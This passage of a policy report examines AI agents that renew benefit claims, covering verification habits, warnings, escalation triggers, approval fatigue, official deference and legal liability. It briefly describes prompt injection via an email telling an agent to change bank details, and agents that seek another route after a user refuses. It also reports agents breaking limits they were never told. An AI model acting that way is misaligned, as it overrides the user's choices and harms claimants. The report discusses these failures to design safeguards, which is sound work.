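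People's reports about themselves are somewhat more favourable. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, Americans rated how often they double-checked AI answers at 3.41 out of 5, but their other replies suggested they did so inconsistently. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a worldwide survey in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying it. In the paper's own survey of 187 users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, 49% said that false answers from AI had not changed their trust in it.

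Whether people check a chatbot's answers seems to depend partly on personal habit. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) answered six questions with help from a chatbot and could consult other sources. Eighty-two opened outside pages for every question, and 63 never did. A disclosure that relies on citizens to check will therefore protect some of them nearly every time and others hardly at all.

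High stakes may prompt more people to check. One respondent in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) often opened the links when the task was consequential, and 11% of Ryser and colleagues' respondents adjusted their trust to the situation. This helps only if people recognise the stakes, and Marta's renewal looked routine.

### What risk information did in an experiment

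Brief warnings may have little effect even on what people think. In November 2023, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British company, tested several chatbot designs on about 5,000 people. Every design increased the share who considered AI trustworthy, and mentioning AI's risks made no difference (BIT, 2024).

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested much fuller warnings than the usual line, "AI can make mistakes". They recorded their hypotheses before collecting data and recruited 500 American adults for an experiment on health questions, not government services. A comparison group of 116 people saw only the usual line below the chat. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each of which named a risk, showed a health conversation in which it occurred and explained what was wrong with the AI's reply. Some people read about general risks and others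 about risks specific to health. Some in each group also read why language models produce such errors. Everyone then saw the same five conversations, on subjects such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness.

Average trust was 2.73 out of 5 among people who had read the cards and 3.13 among those who had not. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones, while the explanations of how models work had no clear effect. But the cards did not make people surer about when to use AI for health questions. Readers averaged 3.85 on that question and the comparison group 3.97, a difference that could be due to chance.

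Participants' written comments suggest a reason. Many resolved to be cautious and to verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. The examples did help some of them. One participant had thought several of the AI's replies were fine until they read on the card what was wrong with them.

In the comparison group, people who knew least about AI trusted it most and were surest about when to use it. The cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed people, but only those who already understood AI well became surer about when to rely on it. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people need some background knowledge to use a warning to make a decision. They tested that knowledge with only two questions, so the pattern needs confirming.

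Zhou and colleagues measured how sure people felt, but not whether they made better decisions. Becoming less sure may be an improvement for a person who had overrated AI. However, the experiment did not compare people's trust with how often the AI was right, so it does not show whether their lower trust was calibrated.

Zhou and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably quantify the risk of a general chatbot, since people can ask it anything. But an agent that renews housing benefit fills in the same boxes thousands of times, so its operator can find out which ones it gets wrong and for whom. The operator can then write the instruction that was missing from the experiment, such as "look at the dates on your payslip". Respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* wanted to know exactly what to check and how often the AI is wrong.

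### Whether a warning shifts the blame

The terms and conditions of the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025) make users responsible for checking the accuracy of its answers. Which? thinks the repeated reminders to do this make it unlikely that a taxpayer could overturn a penalty by citing the tool's mistake. On this view, a warning protects the government more than the citizen. The state chooses to release a tool that is sometimes wrong and saves money on phone calls, while people who asked because they didn't know the rules bear the cost of its errors.

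Jamie Dixon of Wirral Council, commenting on the team's 2024 post, wrote that most of the effort seemed to go into explaining why the product was not good enough, and suggested waiting until AI no longer invented answers. Kuba Bartwicki, the lead designer, replied that accuracy had consistently improved since 2023 and that testing in the open would help the team find the remaining faults.

A stronger defence is that omitting the warning would be worse for the citizen. The benefit rules require Marta to report the right income whether or not she uses an agent. Without the warning, she would have the same duty and less information, and the first pilot showed what people assume about an official tool when nothing corrects them.

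This defence justifies telling people about errors, but it doesn't excuse errors that the operator could have prevented. The operator can see patterns across thousands of forms, while Marta knows her hours, pay rate and the dates on her payslip. A warning divides the work fairly if it prompts her for something only she knows and can check in a minute. A warning to "check that everything is correct" requires her to learn the rules on pay periods, which is the work she wanted to delegate. One respondent in the study of why and how people check said that having to check the results "seems to defeat the purpose of AI".

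### When there is no answer to inspect

GOV.UK Chat's safeguards are designed for citizens who read an answer and then decide what to do. In its October 2025 public record of the tool, DSIT, the UK science department that includes the Government Digital Service (GDS), described users checking the linked pages as the form of human review. It listed no route of appeal because the tool made no decisions, and noted that the tool took no actions for users. GDS has since been exploring simple transactions inspired by Ukraine's Diia.AI, according to its *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025).

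When an agent submits a form, a link to official guidance no longer exposes the most likely mistakes. The guidance page could confirm that Marta must report her monthly pay, but it couldn't show that £1,152 was four weeks' pay. A person who reads a wrong answer can still check it the next morning before acting on it, but a submitted form is already with the office. A service such as Abu Dhabi's AutoGov can renew a licence without asking each time, so there may be no point at which to warn the user.

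GDS found that some users believed an answer from GOV.UK couldn't be wrong. Misunderstandings like this could become more harmful when an agent handles the task. If a government-run agent reports "Your renewal has been accepted", many people will probably think the office has confirmed that their figures were right, when it may only have confirmed that it received a complete form. The message should state which of these the office has confirmed.

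Disclosures for an agent that acts on people's behalf have to come earlier and be more specific than those for one that only gives information. If the agent mishandles claims from people paid every four weeks, for example, the operator should tell people before they grant a mandate, or exclude those claims until it has fixed the fault.

After submission, the citizen needs another way to check the agent's work, such as an estimate of the result. Marta's pay rose by £96 a week, and her benefit falls by 65p for each extra pound, so it should have dropped by about £62 a week. The agent could have told her this and suggested contacting the office if the drop was noticeably smaller. The error made the drop only £48, which she could then have noticed in her first payment instead of six months later. The estimate must be based on her hours and hourly rate, because an estimate based on the misread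 payslip would also be £48, and the wrong payment would look right.

Each of these messages still relies on Marta to read and act on it. If the software can recognise a payslip that covers four weeks, the agent can stop before sending the form and ask her about it, rather than only warning her about such payslips.

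## When the agent should stop and ask a person

An escalation trigger is a condition that requires the agent to stop and pass the matter to the citizen or an official, such as a mismatch between the period on a payslip and the period on the form.

### Conditions that should stop an agent

The most obvious trigger for asking a person is a low confidence score, but it misses any mistake that the agent doesn't suspect. Other triggers are problems in the documents, the planned action or the conversation.

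| Trigger | What it detects | Example from Marta's renewal | Whom to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The agent doubts its own work | It can't read a blurred payslip | Marta |
| Missing or conflicting facts | A gap or contradiction in the documents | Her contract says 24 hours, the office's record says 16 | Marta |
| Irreversible or legally binding step | An action that is hard to undo | Withdrawing the claim, signing a declaration | Marta |
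| Rule that calls for judgement | A question that the written rules leave open | Whether a partner who stays four nights a week lives with her | An official or independent adviser |
| Distress or vulnerability | A need that the form can't meet | She writes that she can't pay this month's rent | A trained person, if she agrees |
| Request beyond the mandate | A step she hasn't authorised | An email tells the agent to change her bank details | Marta |
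| The citizen's own wish | She wants a person | "Can I speak to someone?" | An official |

The agent should ask Marta about what she wants and about facts of her own life, such as how many hours she works. Asking the office for those facts would waste an official's time. The agent should ask the office when it needs an exception, a longer deadline or a rule interpreted, such as whether her partner counts as part of the household under the regulations, because Marta is least able to do that part of the task.

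Passing a case to an official also discloses information. If a personal agent sends the office Marta's question about her partner, the office may start to investigate her claim. Before the agent sends the question, she should decide whether it goes to the office or to an independent adviser.

Distress is the hardest handover trigger to design because software will sometimes detect it where there is none and miss it where it is serious. The agent can reduce the harm of a false alarm by offering to connect the citizen with a person instead of transferring the case automatically, because the citizen can ignore an unnecessary offer but can't take back a message already sent to the office about their distress.

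### When asking is worth the cost

Every question takes someone's time and may delay the claim, so an agent shouldn't ask about everything. As a simple rule, it can weigh that time and delay against the errors that asking would prevent.

Suppose the agent is right with probability p, and the person it could ask is right with probability q. An error costs L, and asking costs c. If the agent goes ahead alone, the expected cost is (1 − p)L. If it asks, the expected cost is c + (1 − q)L. Asking is cheaper when

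c + (1 − q)L < (1 − p)L

which simplifies to

p < q − c/L

If an error costs £600, asking a person costs £6, and that person is right 98% of the time, the agent should ask whenever its own chance of being right is below 0.98 − 6/600 = 0.97. If the error would cost only £10, the threshold falls to 0.98 − 6/10 = 0.38, so the agent should go ahead even with a 40% chance of being right. When an error costs less than about £6.12, asking is never worth it.

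A fixed instruction such as "ask when you are less than 90% sure" is therefore too lax for the first task and too strict for the second. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaces fixed thresholds with a fuller version of the same calculation. Its agent estimates what the user might want, considers the possible replies to a question, and asks only if the replies would improve its choice by enough to outweigh the burden of asking. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and level of burden.

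The rule also shows why it matters whom the agent asks. The figures below are invented, with an error costing £600 in each case.

| Question | Who answers | Chance they are right (q) | Cost of asking (c) | Ask if the agent's chance is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this payslip cover four weeks or a month? | Marta | 99% | £0.50 | 98.9% |
| Does her partner count as living with her? | Marta | 60% | £2 | 59.7% |
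| Does her partner count as living with her? | A benefits official | 95% | £15 | 92.5% |

If the agent is right about partners 80% of the time, accepting Marta's answer would make an error more likely. Asking an official would cost £15 and cut the expected loss by £90.

The hardest number to set is L, the loss from an error. A deduction of £374 could make someone with no savings fall behind on the rent, so L should include that harm too. The agency pays for the official's time, but the citizen bears most of the loss from an error, so an agency that counts only its own costs will set the threshold too low.

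### Why high stakes need their own triggers

The rule works only if the agent estimates p accurately. Agents often overestimate it, which does the most harm where mistakes are expensive. Suppose an agent gives every renewal a score of 99%, but only 90% of them are right. With a threshold of 97%, it never asks. Its errors cost claimants £60 per renewal on average, whereas asking would cost £18 (£6 for the question and £12 for the errors that remain). For the £10 error, the same overconfidence does no harm, because 99% and 90% are both far above the 38% threshold.

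Agents' stated confidence often exceeds their success rate. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested three ways of asking an agent for its confidence on five sets of tasks, including online shopping and household chores in a text simulation. GPT-5.1 was overconfident with every method on every set of tasks, with a calibration error between 0.24 and 0.66. Recalibration can correct the average, but it can't separate good forms from bad ones if both get the same score.

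Rules that make an agent stop before high-stakes actions should not depend on its confidence score. An office can list in advance the actions that always need a person's decision, such as withdrawing a claim or changing bank details, even when the agent is 99.9% confident. Fixed rules also help against prompt injection, since hidden instructions that persuade an agent to take a harmful step may also make it very confident in that step.

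Australia has adopted part of this approach. The *Agentic AI addendum*, a standard for government agencies from the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), calls for a person to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions and for documented escalation pathways. The DTA also wants safeguards in an agent's decision logic to stop it from bypassing approvals.

### How well agents judge when to ask

Missing and conflicting facts are harder to list in advance, so the agent has to notice them itself. Researchers have tested this ability mainly on programming and office tasks, and agents have done badly.

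In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or muddled three to five facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only if the question addressed one of the gaps. With all the information, four leading models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to work out what to ask, they solved 4% to 24%.

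The drop is partly due to the design of the tasks, because nobody could solve one without finding every gap. But the models also missed most of the gaps. The best one resolved 61% of those in the database tasks, and no model resolved more than 37% in the programming tasks. Some models rarely asked questions, while others asked broad ones that missed the point. Newer models may do better. Trinh and colleagues found that training a smaller model to ask well improved both its questions and its results.

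One of their tests applies directly to forms. When the best model could read the instructions but not open the database, it resolved 11% of the gaps instead of 61%. Most gaps became visible only after the work had begun. An agent that asks Marta all its questions before it opens her payslip can't know that the dates are a problem.

Some questions belong at the start of a task, especially questions about its goal. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, left out part of an agent's instructions and supplied it at different points in the task. On the set of tasks where timing mattered most, agents that never learned the missing goal succeeded on 40% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. The figure was 78% when they learned the goal a tenth of the way through and 50% when they learned it after 30%. Learning missing details about input data, such as which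 source to use, still helped up to about halfway. The groups of tasks were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Gulati and colleagues then let three models ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at about the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Marta's agent should ask at the start whether she wants to renew her claim or only report new hours. It can read the payslip before asking about it, but must ask before submitting the form.

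Agents are even worse at noticing rules that nobody told them about. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of model and agent software on 48 tasks, with either complete instructions or instructions that were vague or missing something. When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks completed fell by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. When the limits on the agent's actions were unclear, completion fell by only two points, but the share of runs that stayed within those limits fell by 73 points.

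Counting a violation of a rule the agent never saw is a little harsh, but citizens don't know all the rules either, so their instructions will often leave them out. Huang and colleagues estimated that answering the questions the agents did ask would recover much of the unfinished work but prevent few of the violations. For requests beyond the mandate, refusal by the office is therefore a better safeguard than the agent's judgement.

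Telling an agent to ask when it is unsure isn't enough. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models given this instruction either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Matsnev had more success by having the agent score both its confidence in its next action and how much the user's request left open. Low confidence suggests that the agent should take care, and a very open request suggests that it should ask. Averaged over five models, this improved the agent's choice of when to ask, but GPT-5.1 still recognised only about a tenth of the incomplete shopping requests. Agents also completed slightly fewer tasks with the extra scoring.

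*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces a test based on the principle that a good agent looks for the few facts that would change its decision. Marta's agent could apply it by calculating her benefit under each possible answer to a question. Whether her payslip covers a month or four weeks changes the award by £14.40 a week, so the question is worth a minute of her time. Her job title and the colour of her payslip wouldn't change the award, so the agent shouldn't ask about them.

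An agent also has to choose among questions that are all worth asking. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) describes agents with a fixed limit on interruptions. In one comparison, an agent that chose questions by their estimated value asked about as often as the agent with a limit, but its results were 4.5 points worse. The comparison covered only three GPT models and one threshold. A limit is at least easy for a public service to explain, for example by having the agent say, "I'll ask you no more than three questions."

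Government experience with clarifying questions comes mostly from GOV.UK Chat. During its web pilot, the tool sometimes couldn't answer a question because of how it was phrased, even though official guidance covered the subject. The Government Digital Service responded by letting the tool ask people what they meant. By March 2026, it answered 88% of the questions within its scope. That figure doesn't measure how many answers were correct, and without an earlier rate for comparison, we can't tell how much the clarifying questions helped.

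Clarifying questions can't help someone whose problem depends on their own record. Some users in the GOV.UK Chat pilot wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information, but the chat didn't support this. The team plans to eventually connect people to a department's staff within the same chat.

### What a good handover includes

A handover works if the official can take over without making the citizen start again. Marta's handover should open with the question the official needs to answer, such as "Does a partner who stays four nights a week count as living with the claimant?" The official also needs her mandate, the payslip and other documents, the facts she has confirmed, a list of what the agent has already sent, the deadline and the best way to reach her. Marta should see the file before the agent sends it, because the agent may have summarised her situation wrongly,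 and she should keep a copy as a receipt.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes measurements that a benefits office could borrow. They include how accurately the triggers fire, how long a person takes to acknowledge the case and then to gain competent control of it, how much information reaches that person, and what the agent does in the meantime. The difference between acknowledgement and control matters to Marta because an automatic message saying "We have received your case" would meet a target for acknowledgement without bringing her any closer to an answer.

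The response time should depend on the deadline. A promise to reply in five working days doesn't help Marta if her renewal is due on Friday. The office could treat the date of the handover as the date of the renewal, so that she doesn't lose her claim because she waited for an official.

The wait can still harm Marta even if the clock is stopped, though. Her benefit should fall by about £62 a week. If the office keeps paying the old amount while her case waits, her debt will grow four times as fast as it did with the agent's mistake, reaching about £250 after four weeks. The office would do better to pay an amount based on 24 hours at £12, label it as provisional and correct it after the decision.

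While it waits for a reply, the agent should take no further step on the disputed point. If nobody replies by an agreed time, it should tell Marta and give her a phone number. The office could also accept a renewal with one answer marked "not yet confirmed", so that she could meet the deadline without stating something she doesn't know. Officials need to be able to halt a government-run agent themselves. Under the Australian standard, authorised staff can monitor an agent as it works, change what it does, and pause or stop it (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026).

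People also need a way to reach the office without an agent. The UK police's non-emergency number, 101, receives 20 million calls a year, and about four million are meant for other organisations, such as councils. According to the Home Office's *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time*, a new system for the line tells callers how it has interpreted their reason for calling, and they must accept or reject this. It passes the call to the police if there is any doubt, and callers can always ask for a human handler. A benefits office could copy this, but it would also need a counter or a phone line for people who can't or won't talk to a machine.

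### When people approve everything

Many triggers lead the agent to ask for the citizen's approval, which protects the citizen only if they read the request. Suppose Marta approves whatever she sees. Her chance of being right, q, is then the same as the agent's, p, so the rule gives a threshold just below p, and asking her is never worthwhile.

The largest recent data on approval habits come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. But Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whose sessions included one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came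 early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for an automatic check that would replace most of these requests. The testers also had less to lose than a claimant, because they weren't working on their own projects. The decline with repetition is still worrying for any service that asks for approval at every step.

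Under the threshold rule, fatigue could make approval requests cost more than they save. Suppose an agent gets 10% of renewals wrong, each error costs £600, and claimants catch 13.6% of the errors when asked to approve the form. Each request then saves £8.16 on average, slightly more than its £6 cost. If fatigue cuts the catch rate to 5%, the saving falls to £3.

Smaller studies suggest why people stop reading approval requests. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of the requests, and only three read them carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than growing trust. A personal agent that learns from Marta's approvals could therefore mistake her tiredness for permission to do more.

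The same study also reports that after a refusal, an agent often looks for another way to reach its goal, which some participants experienced as overreach. A refusal should apply to the purpose as well as to the document, so if Marta won't let the agent open her bank statement, it shouldn't take the figure from her email instead.

Sending people fewer and better requests may help. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans its agent presented, compared with 3% of single requests. This supports having people review plans, although they may reject a plan for many reasons besides danger. The automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. A benefits service could likewise have software compare payslip dates with the form and ask Marta only when they don't match. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

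A service can test whether its approval step works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests recording how quickly people approve, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice planted mistakes, which the system blocks before they take effect. A government should run this test with volunteers who know they are in a trial, since a planted mistake in a real claim could frighten someone or damage their trust in the office.

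### When officials defer to the machine

The rule assumed that the person asked would be right 98% of the time, but an experiment suggests that this can be far too high. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance. The multiple-choice questions covered points on which government offices often make mistakes. Caseworkers who saw no chatbot suggestions got 49% right.

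With q at 0.49 and the earlier costs, the threshold drops from 0.97 to 0.48. The agent should then refer only questions that it is more likely to get wrong than right. But the caseworkers couldn't look anything up, and each normally has to cover a dozen or more programmes. A specialist who can consult the rules should do much better, so difficult cases should go to a specialist instead of the next free member of staff.

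The other caseworkers saw suggestions whose accuracy the researchers controlled. Suggestions that were at least 96% accurate raised their scores by 27 percentage points. But on questions where some people saw a wrong suggestion, seeing it cut accuracy from 38% to about 20%. On easy questions, which most people could answer alone, wrong suggestions cut accuracy by about two-thirds. Caseworkers' ratings of a chatbot had almost no correlation with its accuracy.

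Caseworkers also ignored good advice. When every suggestion was correct, they still answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. "Automation bias" usually means excessive deference to machines, so the term doesn't cover this mistake.

Other studies also find that people accept machine output in some cases and not in others. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found from transcripts of real case discussions that workers disregarded mid-range scores. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong mark. When the mark was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the fair one if the harsh mark was labelled as AI-generated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes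 an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort.

These findings affect what the official should see first. If Marta's file opens with "Monthly pay: £1,152, 99% confident", the official may accept the number and look only at the question about her partner. The file could instead show the payslip and ask the official to enter the pay before revealing the agent's figure. *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* tested this order in a simulation of welfare decisions. The share of routine errors that reviewers corrected was 17 to 43 percentage points lower when they saw the algorithm's recommendation before forming a provisional view. AI models played the reviewers, so the result doesn't predict how officials would behave, but it is a reason to test this order with them.

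### Scarce staff and targets for not escalating

Careful review takes time, and many offices have too few people to do it. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues describe understaffed American state agencies that are turning to AI to administer benefits. The offices most likely to want an agent may therefore have the fewest people to answer its questions.

Suppose an office receives 10,000 renewals a month through agents, and its triggers send 8% of them to officials. At 20 minutes each, those 800 cases take about 267 hours, or roughly two people's working time. If the staff can handle only 700, the queue grows by 100 a month. After six months, a new case waits almost four weeks, and officials are under pressure to approve whatever the agent suggests.

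The office could shorten the queue by lowering the threshold so that the agent asks less often, but the extra errors would harm claimants. It should instead send questions of fact to the claimant first, so that officials handle the cases that need judgement. If the queue still grows, the office should limit the kinds of claim the agent may handle.

A target for resolving cases without staff discourages an agent from handing them to a person. Bobbi, an AI assistant that two English police forces launched in 2025, answers common non-emergency questions, according to The National's *UK police to use chatbots as first line in crime fighting* (2026). Isle of Wight Radio's *Police AI Assistant Shortlisted For National Innovation Award* (2026) reports that Bobbi has handled more than 10,000 interactions and resolved over 75% of enquiries without human intervention. Bobbi passes complex cases to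 trained contact handlers.

A high resolution rate can come from good answers, easy questions or a failure to notice who needs help. For example, two assistants might each receive 10,000 enquiries, of which 2,000 need a person. The first passes 2,500 to staff, including 1,900 of those 2,000, so its resolution rate is 75% and it misses 100 people. The second passes on 1,800, including 1,500 of the 2,000. Its resolution rate is higher, at 82%, but it misses 500 people. Some of them may have closed the chat, which a service can easily count as a resolved enquiry.

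An office that publishes a resolution rate should therefore also publish an estimate of the number of missed cases. Staff can make this estimate by reading a random sample of conversations that never reached a person and checking how many people contacted the office again about the same matter. Neither check is expensive, and managers who have both figures will find it harder to reward an agent for keeping people like Marta away from an official.

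## Who answers for a mistake and how it is put right

The benefits office can explain to Marta why it is deducting £374 from her payments, but the explanation doesn't settle who should bear the cost. Suppose she used the assistant from Tilia, the invented company that charges her £3 a month. Marta, Tilia, the developer of the language model that Tilia rents, and the office each had a chance to prevent the error.

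### What each party would say

The office would point out that its form asked for monthly pay and that it applied the right formula to the figure it received. The rules also make Marta responsible for the income she reports. But the office waited six months before comparing that figure with tax data. A check after four weeks would have kept the debt to about £58.

Tilia would reply that it warned Marta about four-week payslips and that she approved £1,152 before the form went in. Marta could answer that Tilia knew about the fault and could have programmed the agent to compare the dates. The model's developer would say that it sells a general-purpose model and that Tilia chose to use it on payslips. This is a good defence unless the developer knew that its model often confuses pay periods and didn't tell its customers.

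Marta uploaded the right payslip and hid nothing. Her weak point is that she approved the figure with the dates in front of her.

By default, Marta pays, because the office has a legal claim against her and can take the money from her benefit without going to court. To recover it from Tilia, she would have to bring her own claim. Tilia's terms probably limit what it owes her, and people rarely sue over a few hundred pounds.

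Marta was never entitled to the £374, so if Tilia paid the whole debt, Marta would be better off than if the agent had made no mistake. Her loss is what the mistake added, such as a penalty, bank charges, hours on the phone or a missed rent payment after a sudden deduction. She also planned her spending around the higher amount in good faith. If the agent had reported too much pay instead, she would have been owed the £374, and she might not get it all back, because some schemes limit how far back corrections can go.

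### Whose agent made the mistake

The same error can have different legal results depending on who runs the agent. Under Britain's Housing Benefit Regulations 2006, a council can't reclaim an overpayment caused by official error if the claimant couldn't reasonably have been expected to notice it. A mistake doesn't count as official error if the claimant, or someone acting for them, caused or materially contributed to it.

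If a government-run agent misread Marta's payslip, she could argue that an official body made the mistake. The office could answer that she contributed by approving the form. If Tilia's agent misread it, the mistake would probably count as one made on Marta's side. Lawmakers wrote the housing benefit rule long before AI agents existed, so a tribunal would have to decide how it applies. The rule also protects fewer people now, because universal credit has replaced housing benefit for most working-age claimants, and the government can reclaim universal credit overpayments even when officials caused them.

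A government-run agent would have the advantage of being able to check tax records before sending the form. But the state would also be collecting the debt, so it would have little reason to tell Marta that she could challenge the decision. Tilia has a different reason to keep quiet about its own errors, since admitting one might lead to a complaint or a cancelled subscription. Whoever runs the agent should therefore have a duty to tell affected users when they find a fault.

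British consumer law gives Marta some protection as Tilia's customer. *When AI Acts* (Chan, 2026) summarises guidance from the UK consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, that a business is responsible for its AI agents even if another company designed or supplied them. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and ordered to compensate customers. Tilia therefore couldn't avoid its duties to Marta by blaming the model's developer, although it might recover some of the cost from that company under their contract. The guidance concerns businesses, so it offers much less to someone who used a free agent run by the state.

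### How far a disclaimer protects the operator

The best-known ruling on a wrong answer from a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot said passengers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, but linked to a page explaining that the airline didn't give it after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and the tribunal ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

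The tribunal described the airline as arguing, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. This reasoning counts against an operator that tries to excuse a wrong answer by pointing to a link to the correct rule.

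The case is weaker evidence about explicit warnings, because Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but didn't put the relevant part before the tribunal, so the tribunal never had to weigh a clear disclaimer. A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" would probably have added little to the link. Tilia's instruction to look at the payslip dates might count for more, because Marta could have followed it in a minute. The ruling doesn't bind other courts.

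Public bodies are in a stronger position than airlines, because an official's wrong advice usually can't change what the law entitles someone to receive. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired US Navy welder had asked a government employee how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. He followed the answer, which was out of date, and lost six months of payments. The US Supreme Court ruled against him because the government may not pay money that Congress has not authorised. A citizen who relied on plainly wrong advice from a government-run agent could lose in the same way.

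A government also can't reuse the terms of use of a question-answering tool unchanged for an agent. The Government Digital Service has users of GOV.UK Chat agree not to enter personal data, but an agent needs that data to renew a benefit claim.

Later cases have begun to deal with software that acts for someone. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screened applicants for employers. The judge reasoned that the employers had delegated part of their hiring to the company. The ruling didn't find Workday liable, but it suggests that a supplier may sometimes have to answer for a mistake along with its customer.

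Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, filed in November 2025, is closer to personal agents. It concerns an agent that shops through customers' own Amazon accounts, and Amazon argues that the agent needs Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. If courts accept that argument, an office could take action against Tilia for entering its website, even though Marta had agreed. Such a ruling would not decide who pays for the agent's mistakes.

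### What the law covers

Laws on automated decisions mainly protect people from the agency's software. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national or EU law authorises, provided there are safeguards. The article applies to any automated processing, so it could cover the simple program that calculated Marta's benefit. But the mistake was her agent's entry on the form, which is not a decision by the office, so the article does little about it.

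The UK loosened its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D from February 2026. An organisation may now make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if it informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, so these matter more in a disability claim than in Marta's renewal. Chan reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, is preparing a code of practice on automated decisions.

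The EU's AI Act deals with benefit decisions more directly. It classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to judge eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says that if nobody can find out why a system reached its result, it is hard to tell whether it treated a benefit applicant, for example, unfairly. The Act requires accuracy, logs and human oversight for high-risk systems.

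Those duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union adopted an amending law that moved their start date for benefit systems to 2 December 2027. Older high-risk systems generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly after that date, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

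Canada's federal government has had a narrower rule since 2019, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Before a department uses software to make or support a decision about someone, it has to assess the likely impact. It then has to give notice, explain the decision and tell the person how to challenge it. A human must take part in high-impact decisions.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Covers a benefit decision by an agency | Covers an error by the citizen's own agent |
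|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force since 2018 | Yes, if no person is meaningfully involved | Generally no |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | In force since February 2026 | Yes, if no person is meaningfully involved | Generally no |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | From December 2027, with a 2030 deadline for older public systems | Yes, if the system counts as AI | Generally no |
| Canada's directive | In force since 2019 | Yes, for federal departments | No |

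Even after 2027, the AI Act may not apply to the office's calculation, because its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The Act's penalties also don't compensate anyone. Under the amending law, the European Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply, but the money goes into the EU budget.

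General data protection law lets Marta ask Tilia for a copy of her data, have errors corrected and claim compensation for harm caused by a breach. But she would first need to know which company to ask. Chan notes that the ICO finds it difficult to determine who is responsible for personal data when one company supplies the model, another the tools and a third the service.

A new EU directive on defective products treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable without proof of negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses like Marta's, so it does not fill the gap.

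The gap is widest when an agent wrongly tells someone they don't qualify. The person never applies, so the office makes no decision and there is nothing to appeal. The loss could be far larger than Marta's, and no official record would show it.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

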